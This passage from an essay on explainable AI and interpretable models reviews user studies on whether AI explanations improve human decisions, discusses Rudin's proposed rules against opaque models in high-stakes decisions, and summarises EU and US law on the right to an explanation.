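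Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time, so the biased AI made them less accurate. Explanations recovered about two of the eleven percentage points lost, a gain that could be due to chance. The differences for neurosurgeons and for visual puzzles could also be due to chance. The dermatologists' gain was statistically significant but small (0.29 standard deviations), and 34 of them improved while 20 got worse. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment with expert dermatologists in which explanations brought no improvement over advice alone.

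The result for the logic questions is very different. The AI was right on six of the ten questions each person answered, so a person's accuracy was

0.6 × agreement with right advice + 0.4 × recovery from wrong advice

where recovery means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and finding the right one. With advice alone, agreement was 62.5 percent and recovery was 27.5 percent. With explanations they were 89.2 and 47.5 percent. People both followed good advice more and corrected more of the bad advice, and they beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 percent. Explanations written by human experts helped much less, raising accuracy to only 55.5 percent.

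Text explanations did not have this effect on visual puzzles. In another experiment with 100 people, those who got text explanations agreed with 84.2 percent of the right advice but recovered from only 16.2 percent of the wrong advice. That was the lowest recovery rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The contrast is probably because readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, while a heatmap shows which parts of the input most affected the AI's output but gives no reasoning to check. If so, it hardly matters whether ChatGPT's text describes how it reached its answer, because readers are checking the argument itself. But the experiment had only 20 people per group, so researchers should repeat it before designers rely on it.

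Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the puzzle study with 27 people, average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when explanations appeared, but accuracy did not improve. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, found the same pattern among 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases. The reviewers saw one of eight versions of SHAP or no explanation. No version reliably changed their accuracy, with the odds of a correct decision between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half.

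Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also compared these outcomes with standard measures of explanations, including deletion tests. Explanations that scored better on these measures were not clearer to people and did not make them more confident. A developer who picks the explainer with the highest fidelity therefore can't assume it will be the most useful.

Making explanations more persuasive doesn't solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30 percent of the people who saw only an AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also saw neutral explanations, but lower among those who saw explanations written to be either more or less persuasive.

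*Beyond AI advice* proposes that a person and the AI judge each case independently, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree. In data from 1,423 people, this was more accurate than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. The method needs a second person for disputed cases, but nobody has to interpret an explanation.

These trials leave Rudin's main question largely open because they did not compare decisions made with an interpretable model to decisions made with an explained opaque one. Bell and colleagues did compare the two kinds of model, but they measured understanding rather than the quality of decisions. The trials do weaken the case for relying on explanations to protect people from a faulty opaque model, because the clinicians were shown evidence of bias and still followed much of the bad advice.

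### Rudin's two proposed rules

Rudin's stricter rule would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Under that rule, selling an opaque model despite such an alternative could count as a form of false advertising. Her weaker rule would require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable methods. She expects this to make them try those methods seriously, since careless attempts would invite criticism.

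Companies can object that the stricter rule would destroy their business, because a firm that charges for each prediction can't earn much from three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin considers this a major obstacle that only policy can remove. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She concedes that a rule applied too broadly could discourage companies from useful work. She also points out that the seller of a secret model doesn't suffer the consequences of its mistakes. During the California wildfires of 2018, a proprietary model that Google used rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars, and the public can't find out why.

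Another defence of secrecy is that people would manipulate a score if they knew its formula. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises her credit score also becomes a better borrower. This is true of paying off debt but less true of features that merely correlate with repayment, such as the average age of a person's accounts, which she can raise by becoming an authorised user of a relative's old credit card.

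Both rules also cost money, since even the weaker one would require organisations to build a second model for comparison, often without analysts trained to do so.

The hardest part of the stricter rule is deciding what counts as equal accuracy. On Bell and colleagues' housing data, the best opaque model was right 89 percent of the time and the best interpretable one 88 percent. But tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they care about the share of the top-ranked quarter that is correctly flagged. That share was 85 percent for the opaque model and 78 percent for the best interpretable one. A regulator could call the models equal or clearly unequal, depending on the measure.

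Chance adds to the difficulty. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 88 percent has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Even a real difference may be hard to classify. For example, Selbæk and Hammer found a gap of 0.017 in AUC between opaque models and an additive one, and a rule would have to specify whether a gap of that size justifies opacity.

A regulator could set in advance how much more accurate an opaque model must be than an interpretable one before it may be used, such as one percentage point on a measure that fits the decision. That would go beyond Rudin's rule, which never requires anyone to give up accuracy and would therefore allow an opaque bail score that was only slightly better than an interpretable one. Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, and that it is better to face this trade-off openly than to rely on explanations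 of opaque models.

### What the law requires

European and American law give people some right to an explanation, but none of the main provisions requires an interpretable model. Rudin found it unclear whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, required an explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation of automated decisions, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. If a company claims that the information is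 a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

Under this ruling, a bank can keep its neural network and tell an applicant how much lower their debt would have had to be to change the result. An explanation based on a surrogate model that uses a feature the network never uses would presumably not comply, however high the surrogate's fidelity, because it doesn't describe what the bank applied. Publishing an interpretable model might not be enough either, if the applicant can't follow the formula.

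The ruling concerns automated decisions, but Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output, for example in hiring or credit scoring. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which this right depends, to as late as December 2027.

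In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the specific main reasons for the refusal. These must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In one method that the official commentary accepts for lenders that use credit scores, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of other applicants and lists the factors on which she fell furthest short. A scorecard or an additive model supplies those points directly. A neural network has no points for each factor, so the lender needs an explainer to estimate them, and errors in the explainer can give the applicant the wrong reasons.
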